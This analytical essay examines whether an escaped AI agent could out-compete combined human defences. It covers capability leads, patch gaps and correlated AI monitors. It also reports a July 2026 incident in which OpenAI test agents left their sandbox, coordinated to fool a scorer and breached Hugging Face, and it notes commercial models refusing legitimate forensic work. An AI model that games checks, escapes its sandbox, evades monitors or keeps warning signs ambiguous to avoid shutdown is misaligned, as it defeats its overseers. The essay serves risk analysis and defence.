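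Suppose a model had to get all 32 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each. It would finish 19% of the time at 95% per step and 52% of the time at 98%. To finish 6 times in 10, it would need about 98.4%. A real agent can retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase how often a model finishes. This matters to the company under attack, because an intruder who fails after 30 steps does much less damage than one who completes all 32. So Christiano could be right that the underlying skill improves smoothly, and defenders could still find that attacks suddenly begin to succeed.

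AISI's latest result may be another case of this. Its newest and hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

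The models also invented methods during the attack, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But they had advantages that a real intruder might not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the network's router gave them a head start. The builders had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections, and no security team was watching. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given such a team some time to notice the attack.

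Even with those caveats, this is a lot of progress in eight months. Before April, no publicly released model had completed even The Last Ones. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though the institute raised them throughout the year. Forecasts based on the steady trend of earlier years would have been too low more than once.

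### Leads between the leading developers

A jump in capability, however large, gives an agent a lasting lead only if nobody else makes a similar one soon afterwards. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed in its testing, and they came from rival companies in the same month. The two companies had presumably been working on similar ideas with similar amounts of hardware. Hanson's account predicts this sort of coincidence, unlike Yudkowsky's picture of a lone team with the last insight.

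General ability is at least as closely contested. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score of 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which put Google less than three months behind at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, and its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is worth about four months of progress. This is a respectable jump, and it came from a company where AI was already speeding up research. But a single model can score above the trend by luck.

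Rivals may also need less than four months to catch up on four months of progress, because they may already have a better model in training. When the lead changes every few months, each new leader's advantage starts to shrink on the day of release, because its competitors began their next models well before then.

### Leads over models anyone can download

Researchers have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models more often than the gaps between companies. The open-closed gap matters here because both attackers and defenders can use open models. In the table, a lag of four months means the best open models performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

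| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (Cyber-ECI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, another index | 3 months |

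AISI's July estimate is a range because AISI used two kinds of test. On short tasks that each needed a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The long attacks are closer to what an agent at large would have to do, but AISI had fewer of them and treats that comparison as weaker evidence.

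The October figure is for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the same model at Anthropic and concluded that it could build complete exploits without human help. About five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this with sophisticated exploits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarming people about a competitor's free model, but by publishing this conclusion it also admitted that little of its own advantage remained.

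Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a November test by the evaluation company Vals. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved 81% of its goals in two simulated corporate networks, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the agent had to break into one company to reach another. The OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 goals there, and the DeepSeek model completed 21. An average over many tasks can understate a lead on the longest and hardest ones.

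### Why the gap is probably larger than it looks

The measured lag depends on which tests researchers use. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, the open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. This is probably because some developers train on public test questions or very similar material, so their models do better on those tests than on unfamiliar work. CAISI's scores fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on a well-known set of science questions but did about half as well as they did on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs.

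The private figure could be too high for a different reason. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a good model perform worse. The size of this effect is unclear. A gap between the two sets of figures seems more likely than either extreme.

Researchers can measure how long a lead lasted only after someone has closed it, and the most impressive leads may still be open. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the April jumps. In Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days.

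Even converting the gap into months is imprecise, because the result depends on the method. In May, Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight ECI points between open and closed models, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. But it estimated the lag at four months, because it looked up when closed models had first reached the open models' scores. Models arrive in bursts, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

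The time a company holds a model before releasing it is probably the most important part of the gap for a runaway agent. Public comparisons leave out this time, which may be months, because they count from the release date. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American developers spend those months testing while Chinese developers keep improving their models, which makes the Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. If a closed model is six months ahead at release and its developer had held it for three months before that, the full gap is closer to nine months.

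An agent that escaped during those three months would be ahead of everything the public could use. Its lead over the other large developers would be smaller, since they hold unreleased models as well. If two rivals each keep their best model back for three months, the gap between their private models is the same as the gap between their public ones. The private gap is wider only if one company waits longer than the other or has made a jump that nobody outside knows about. Outsiders can't easily rule that out. Before April 2026, for example, few people outside Anthropic could have known how good Mythos Preview was.

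### What a lead of several months is worth

A seven-month lead can be ample for someone who acts quickly, even though it sounds short next to the century-sized jumps in the AI Impacts survey. In the earlier model of an agent spreading between computers, the noisy agent doubled the number of computers it held about every four days. In six months it could double 45 times, far more than it would need to take every computer in the world. The cautious agent doubled every fifteen days, so in six months it would double 12 times and turn 100 machines into about 400,000. With a two-month lead it would double four times and reach 1,600.

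But these calculations assume that nobody can slow the agent down without having an equally good model. The defenders stopped the noisy agent just by finding captured machines sooner, which may depend more on better monitoring than on better AI. A lead in model quality gives the agent more time only if that quality prevents people from responding.

A lead helps the agent less if its plan has slow stages. Training two successors at three months each would use up a six-month lead. If the agent must also build factories or win political power, rivals will have passed its original level long before it finishes. A decisive lead would therefore require either a much bigger jump than any yet measured or a plan that takes only weeks.

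In an ordinary attack, a weaker model that acts in the days before a security fix reaches users can succeed where a stronger one acting a week later might fail. Software makers often publish the code of a fix before users receive the repaired program, and an attacker can study that code to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 this task for the Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each, although it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. It failed to do the same with Google's Chrome.

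On CAISI's index, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time. If the first solves it once in a hundred attempts, the better one should solve it about nine times in a hundred. Chess ratings use the same spacing, but they come from games between players, so a 400-point advantage there does mean ten-to-one odds against the opponent. CAISI's scores come from fixed tasks with no opponent, so they don't measure how often one model would beat another, let alone how often it would beat a security team with a model of its own.

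Readers can make the same mistake with Epoch AI's probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. That figure is how sure Epoch AI is of the ranking. It would approach 100% if more testing confirmed even a tiny difference, and the lower-ranked model might still win nearly half of the contests between the two.

An agent's lead also depends on the opponent. The agent may be a few weeks ahead of the best rival developer, six months ahead of anyone using open models, and years ahead of a hospital that has not updated its servers since 2023. Fakti reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review any cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier.

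## What the combined defences can bring to bear

A hospital with neglected servers and a cloud company with a large security team may oppose the same agent, but it isn't obvious how strong they are together. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied a general version of this problem, in which everyone benefits from a shared good whether or not they helped provide it. Sometimes people's efforts add up. Sometimes the result is only as good as the smallest effort, as when a chain breaks at its weakest link. Sometimes it is as good as the largest effort, because one success is enough for everyone.

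Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate how computer security can depend on the work of several defenders. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, every extra builder helps. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only the laziest builder's work matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

### Detection, neglected servers and shared repairs

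Efforts to detect an intruder mostly add up. Suppose the agent has broken into 500 companies, and each has a 1% chance of noticing it in any given week. On average, a single company would take almost two years to notice. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 notices in the first week, and if that company publishes what it saw, the others can look for the same signs.

Keeping the agent out of every server is a weakest-link task, because a single out-of-date server may be all it needs for a first foothold. If each of 1,000 servers has a 99.9% chance of being fully up to date, there is still a 63% chance that at least one isn't. With 10,000 servers, at least one is almost certain to be out of date.

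With shared software, one good repair can protect everyone, even if many other people have tried and failed to write one. In October 2026, developers of Linux, the free operating system that many servers use, repaired a flaw that let outsiders attack a machine without logging in. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the repair changed four lines of code.

But each server's owner still had to get the fix and install it. The main Linux project had it by mid-October, but on 31 October two major suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. A security researcher's scan found about 2.1 million servers that outsiders could reach through the affected networking feature. Owners who knew about the problem could switch that feature off while they waited.

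The table shows how efforts combine for five things the defenders might try to do.

| Task | How efforts combine | Whom the agent has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the agent somewhere | They add up | Everyone who is watching and shares what they see |
| Keep it out of every server | Weakest member | The owner of the worst-run server |
| Refuse to rent it computers | Weakest member | The least careful provider |
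| Write a repair for shared software | Best member | The best team working on it |
| Remove every copy of it | Weakest member | The owner who searches least carefully |

So whether the agent is smarter than its combined opponents changes from row to row. Criminals without much skill already get into the world's worst-run servers, so an agent wouldn't have to be clever to do the same. To stay ahead of the repairs, it would have to outdo the best software team and the models and hardware that team uses. To stay hidden while it spreads, it would have to fool nearly everyone who is looking.

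The defenders can also lose one of these contests without losing the larger one. Suppose the agent is on 400 machines and each owner has a 99% chance of finding and removing it. The chance that all 400 succeed is under 2%, and on average four copies survive. But if *R*, the number of new machines that each captured machine leads to, is down to 0.6, those four will lead to only about six more before the outbreak ends. The defenders have failed to wipe the agent out at the first attempt, but it is nowhere near beating them all together. (A survivor that hides and waits for a new exploit could still start another outbreak.)

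### Who pays for a defence that everyone shares

When one good repair protects everybody, each person is tempted to wait for someone else to write it. Hirshleifer showed that people provide too little of a shared good in such cases. He also showed that the problem is much milder when everyone's protection is only as good as the smallest contribution, because anyone who slacks then lowers their own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly agreed with the theory.

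Unpaid volunteers do most of the security repairs for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The team that assigns public records to flaws in many JavaScript projects stopped all security work except watching for emergencies from 17 September to 6 October 2026, so its members could rest. No emergencies came. An agent looking for a good moment to attack could have read about the break on the team's website.

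Varian finds that when a system is only as reliable as its weakest member and members' costs differ, adding members makes it less reliable, because each newcomer might be the new weakest link. Adding members makes a system more reliable when it depends on their combined effort. A million extra companies on the internet would therefore make it more likely that someone notices the agent, but would also give the agent more poorly secured servers to choose from.

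Varian also models a contest in which the chance of keeping the system safe depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The side with the lower cost of effort, relative to what it stands to gain or lose, has the advantage. The attacker gives up if the defender has this advantage, but otherwise the defender has to do everything it can and remains under attack.

Suppose a unit of effort costs $1,000 for either side, a break-in would cost a hospital $2 million, and the attacker would gain $100,000 from it. The ratio of effort to stakes is 1 to 2,000 for the hospital and 1 to 100 for the attacker, so the attacker gives up. But if the same exploit works on 100 hospitals, the attacker would gain $10 million from the same effort. Its ratio becomes 1 to 10,000, and it outmatches every hospital defending itself alone. If the hospitals pay for one repair together, they protect $200 million,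 their ratio becomes 1 to 200,000, and the attacker gives up again.

In this example, the hospitals win by combining, without becoming any more skilled. But the model assumes that they can organise in time and that the attacker values a foothold about as much as a criminal seeking money would. An agent trying to take over the world might value it far more.

### What the defenders have that the agent lacks

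The defenders have far more compute than the agent. 1% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be nearly four times as many as an agent could rent for a year with $100 million in stolen money. But most of the world's AI chips are already being used to serve customers and do research, so the advantage depends on whether their owners are willing to interrupt that work for defence.

Some software makers also get early access to frontier models, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. An agent running on a downloaded open-weight model would be six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. An escaped copy of an unreleased model would be level with its developer but ahead of most other defenders, who would need that developer's help.

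Software makers can read their own source code, the human-readable instructions from which they build a program. Outsiders attacking a product like Windows have only the finished program, which is much harder to understand. AI has made the lack of source code less of an obstacle. Anthropic gave 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, to Mythos Preview, and the model turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

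The defenders also own the places where the agent has to operate. A cloud company can close an account, an employer can cancel a stolen password, and a network operator can block traffic. If none of that works, the owner of a building can turn off the power. The agent can't do the same to them unless it first takes over their equipment.

### Project Glasswing and the rush to find flaws

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use the defenders' early access to AI models to make software safer. Anthropic started it in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

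Extra spending could explain part of the surge in recorded flaws that Epoch AI found at 21 organisations, where the count reached 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. Suppose an older model finds ten serious flaws for every $100,000 a company spends on searching. If the company spends $362,000 and the flaws don't get harder to find, the same model will find about 36, which is about the same percentage rise. With up to $100 million of free usage on offer, a rise of this kind is plausible. The startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in a preselected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, but the claim is still evidence against attributing the whole surge to the new model.

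Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, and that fits this explanation too. It hardly matters to defenders whether the model or the money spent accounts for the discoveries, because they now know about flaws that attackers could have exploited for years.

Counts of public records are a poor measure of how many flaws defenders find. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla repaired 31 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, and only three of those 271 got a public record of their own. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate notice for each flaw it finds itself. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) points out that software makers don't have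 to record the flaws they discover internally. A count can therefore jump because a company has changed how it reports flaws.

### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the end. Attackers used to have the edge, it argues, because a skilled person could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to find all of them. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find the same flaws as attackers and fix them. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that humans could discover but Mythos Preview could not.

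Finding flaws first helps defenders only if attackers tend to find the same ones, and there is some evidence that they do. Hackaday reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Fixing some of a program's flaws can help a lot when an attack needs more than one. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with limited access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside it and another to get out. Suppose an attacker knows ten of each, which makes 100 possible pairs. If the defenders find and fix six of each, only 16 pairs remain.

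However, the supply of flaws may be very large. In October 2026, OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account full control of the machine. The search took ten days and cost about $1.2 million. In the same ten days, other people fixed more than 100 flaws of this type and publicly discussed about 300 more. OpenAI is reporting its findings to the Linux developers, but an attacker with a similar model and budget could have run the same search and kept the results secret.

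Checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, as Anthropic itself wrote in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by November and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost none of the flaws in an earlier report had been fixed, and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to understand why.

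The figure of 217 can't include everything, because a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It seems to cover mainly the software that Anthropic scanned itself, much of which volunteers maintain. These volunteers also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

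Wealthy software makers are doing better. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. So the defence is improving fastest where one company owns the software and can pay to fix it, and an agent would do better to attack software without such an owner.

Of about 95,000 security flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, roughly 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Some of the others may be useless to attackers, and some may have been exploited without anyone noticing. The number may also be small because there are few skilled attackers, and capable agents would change that.

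### When a repair helps the attacker

Security researchers call the time between publishing a repair and getting it to users the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used this gap to build its six Firefox attacks. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. It made web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer without a click.

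The price of about $1,000 per attack is a little misleading, because Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment and working out the method. An attacker starting from nothing would also have some of those costs, but only once.

The published repairs weren't enough by themselves, because Firefox's other protections stopped the model until it added a second, unpublished flaw. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on this combination, so the six successes are weaker evidence than six unrelated break-ins would be. Mozilla repaired the unpublished flaw on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The model failed against Chrome after similar spending, though a better model or better instructions might succeed.

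The work by Ament and colleagues gives reason to doubt that providers would cut off a hostile agent. Several companies host GLM-5.3, and none of the providers the researchers used blocked the work or raised an alarm. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same.

Defenders can shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but a week is still many times longer than 12 hours. Mozilla also waits until users have the repair before publishing some of the tests that reveal how a flaw works. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that, after the study, Mozilla planned to avoid publishing repairs for different layers of protection at the same time, so that an attacker who learns of one flaw gets fewer hints about the second.

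Fast repairs from a software maker are of limited use if customers install them slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the eight exploits in Anthropic's Windows test took about 5.7 hours. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic estimates that a Windows repair typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices, and that computers often don't restart to finish installing it until day 11. Companies delay because they first test whether a repair crashes other software, and because many repairs require switching something off. An intruder doesn't have to worry about crashing a hospital's booking system, as the hospital's own staff do.

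### An experiment with AI on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 15-minute matches between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. The teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full control of their machines, while the attacking agents knew only an address.

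| Outcome | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It repaired a flaw and kept the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defending agents did almost twice as well as the attackers when they did not have to keep the service running, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. With that requirement added, their advantage disappeared. They often broke something that worked by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins.

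Although only 15.2% of the defences counted as successful, attackers got into just 13 of the 46 machines. Most of the other 33 stayed safe because the attack failed, even though the defender had repaired nothing or had interrupted the service. Balassone and colleagues count those cases as failed defences, which is reasonable for measuring the defending agent's skill, but the machine's owner would probably judge them less harshly.

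The experiment also does not show that attack and defence are equally strong. With so few matches, the true difference between the success rates for getting in and for repairing a flaw without interruption could be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The model dates from May 2025, the agents sometimes needed human help, and 15 minutes is very short for an attack with several stages.

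More importantly, each defender was alone. It could not ask a software maker for a tested patch, and no provider could cut the attacker off. Both sides also had the same model and the same amount of time. The experiment therefore removed nearly everything that makes the combined defences stronger than a single defender, leaving a roughly even fight.

The need to keep things running also limits a more ambitious defence. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, describes a speculative future in which organisations' own AI agents find and repair flaws in running software without waiting for the maker. This would close much of the patch gap, but someone would have to trust the repairs, and it is unclear who would be liable if one broke the product. According to the essay, the balance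 has long favoured attackers.

### Defenders that share the attacker's faults

Many defenders will rely on the same few models, and one of those may also be running the attack. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of attacks. But if both are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same attacks, so the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed.

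If an attacker knows that a company's monitor runs on an open-weight model, it can download that model and practise against it until something gets past, without the company seeing the failed attempts. A method that works will probably also work on every other company with the same monitor, so together these companies are little more likely to detect the attacker than one of them alone.

Defenders can also benefit from using the same model as the attacker. Two copies of one model probably find many of the same flaws in a program, so a defender who searches first can fix those the attacker would have found. But using similar models makes monitoring less effective, so it would be sensible to search for flaws with the best model available and watch for intruders with several different ones.

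It would be worse if the defending AI weren't trying to stop the attacker, because the compute and access that the defenders gave it would then help the other side. Karnofsky's argument about AIs cooperating against people, regardless of who owns the AIs, depends on this possibility. An agent that took over with help from the defenders' systems would not have shown that it was smarter than all of them, but the people who relied on those systems would still lose.

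### What intelligence can't get past

Some defences are no easier for a smarter attacker to beat. Suppose a vault opens with a random ten-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong guesses. Anyone who has no information about the code has a 3 in 10 billion chance of guessing it, and thinking a million times faster doesn't improve those odds. No message sent over the internet can erase a backup disk sitting unplugged on a shelf, and no software can run on a server without electricity.

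Sceptics of takeover conclude from this that intelligence and speed can't defeat well-prepared physical defences. They are right that being smarter helps an agent choose better only among the actions it can take, and that people who control the buildings can block many of those actions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence can have effects without a means of acting.

But an intelligent attacker would try to deceive or bribe somebody who knows the code, or persuade the vault's owner that the lock needs replacing, rather than guess the code. The backup is safe only until someone plugs it in to restore a damaged system, and the agent would want to reach it then. Human helpers can carry things into places no network reaches. Defenders also lose the advantage of physical control if the agent takes over machines that move, like the drones in Gwern's story.

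People also have to decide to use their physical control. Suppose a data centre manager sees a kind of alarm that is real one time in 50, and shutting down for a day costs $10 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $500 million of damage when the alarm is real. A manager who doesn't know what is happening elsewhere will probably wait for better evidence. An agent that understands this can try to avoid a shutdown by keeping every sign ambiguous, without disabling the power switch.

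The agent's speed matters most here, but defenders can prepare for it. A data centre's operators could decide in advance which warning signs will automatically disconnect a group of machines, much as a fuse cuts off a circuit. Disconnecting only that group would limit the disruption from a false alarm. However, few owners will pay for such arrangements before they have seen an attack, and each false alarm will make customers less patient.

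Physical defences also work only on machines that the defenders can find. If an agent is running in a known building, its owner can turn it off in minutes, however intelligent it is. But if it has copies in forty countries, some on servers rented under false names and some in private homes, the defenders have to find them and then persuade forty governments and some property owners to help.

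## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on computers that OpenAI could have switched off at any time. They began using leaked Hugging Face logins on 10 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. The attack is the closest thing so far to a real trial of the five links, because capable agents that nobody had told to attack got into a company that was trying to keep intruders out.

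### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

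Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but could install software from Artifactory, a storage service that all the agents shared. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later joined the attack ran an unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be very persistent. About 5% ran Sol.

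On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory, and it asked for help. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 53 agents had posted on this message board within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

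Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. The agents spent the next several days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the effort did not raise their scores.

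The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Hugging Face hosts material from hacking tests. In a reconstruction quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company inferred that the agents wanted to cheat and thought it might hold the solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions.

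### Five days inside and outside Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion: A Technical Timeline of the July 2026 Incident*, on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily counts below come from the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and most of the events come from OpenAI's technical report.

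| Day | Recorded actions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Took over another company's test application and used it as a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Read passwords from a Hugging Face server, then ran commands on it |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Collected database and messaging credentials |
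| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Downloaded private source code before Hugging Face shut them out |

Early on Saturday, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make the server processing it return some of the server's own files. Those files included credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent got a server to run the agent's commands. Less than 13 hours after that, the agents had expanded their access from one server process to administrator access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

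An ordinary mistake by Hugging Face helped the agents a great deal. The company had given one internal account full control of several clusters, and the agents stole that account's credential. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy of the attack were new, not its techniques. That is mostly right about how the agents spread once inside. But they also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's own software, so better routine security alone might not have kept them out.

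The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published software was clean. The agents gained the ability to change private source code and drafted a change, but the change never reached the running service.

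Accounts differ on whether the attack affected customers. noze reads the July timeline as ruling out any effect on customer or partner data. OpenAI's report, published a month later, describes agents downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to another hacking test and doesn't seem to have held personal records, but the download is still hard to reconcile with noze's reading.

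### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with catching the attack. The company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of suspicious signals eventually revealed the intrusion.

However, the system was slow to alert anyone. According to noze, several monitoring tools picked up parts of the attack as it happened, but nothing gave the alerts the right priority or put them together. The busiest two days were a weekend. In its statement on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. By then the agents had been reading its credentials for two days. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

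*How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders blocked a path. To remove them, Hugging Face had to fix the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, nearly 58 hours after they first obtained files from a server.

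The company then had to work out what the agents had done. Reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand would have taken too long, so staff gave the records to leading commercial models, which refused the task. noze identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The attackers' models were running without their usual safeguards.

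Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from June, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. The model helped decode the attackers' data, and the full analysis recovered four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but good enough for this job. In an emergency, a defender may therefore get more from a weaker model it controls than from a better one that refuses to help.

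Few victims could have done the same. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and has its own chips, whereas a hospital would probably have had to find an outside firm with a suitable model while the attack was going on.

### Why the attack ended

Hugging Face's lockout on Monday ended the attack, but the attack had already shrunk for reasons that had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. They doubt that the agents had used up their computing budgets, because so many stopped together and they saw no agents discussing such a deadline. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so the agents' biggest setback may have been an accident.

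One coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might supply the programs used in the test, which would have let the agents replace a hard target with an easy one. Agents searched for a connection but found none, and the coordinator turned to other things.

Recorded actions fell by half between Saturday and Sunday, but the agents that remained did some of the most serious damage. On Sunday afternoon they took credentials for the production databases. That night they connected to Hugging Face's private network, and early on Monday they downloaded the source code. So the lockout interrupted an attack that was smaller than before but had reached deeper into the company. When their keys stopped working, some of the remaining agents waited for service to resume, and one posted a note saying it had lost access.

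Nobody knows how long Hugging Face would have needed if all 700 had still been running. The company apparently didn't recognise the attack over the weekend, even when it was at its largest, which is a reason for pessimism.

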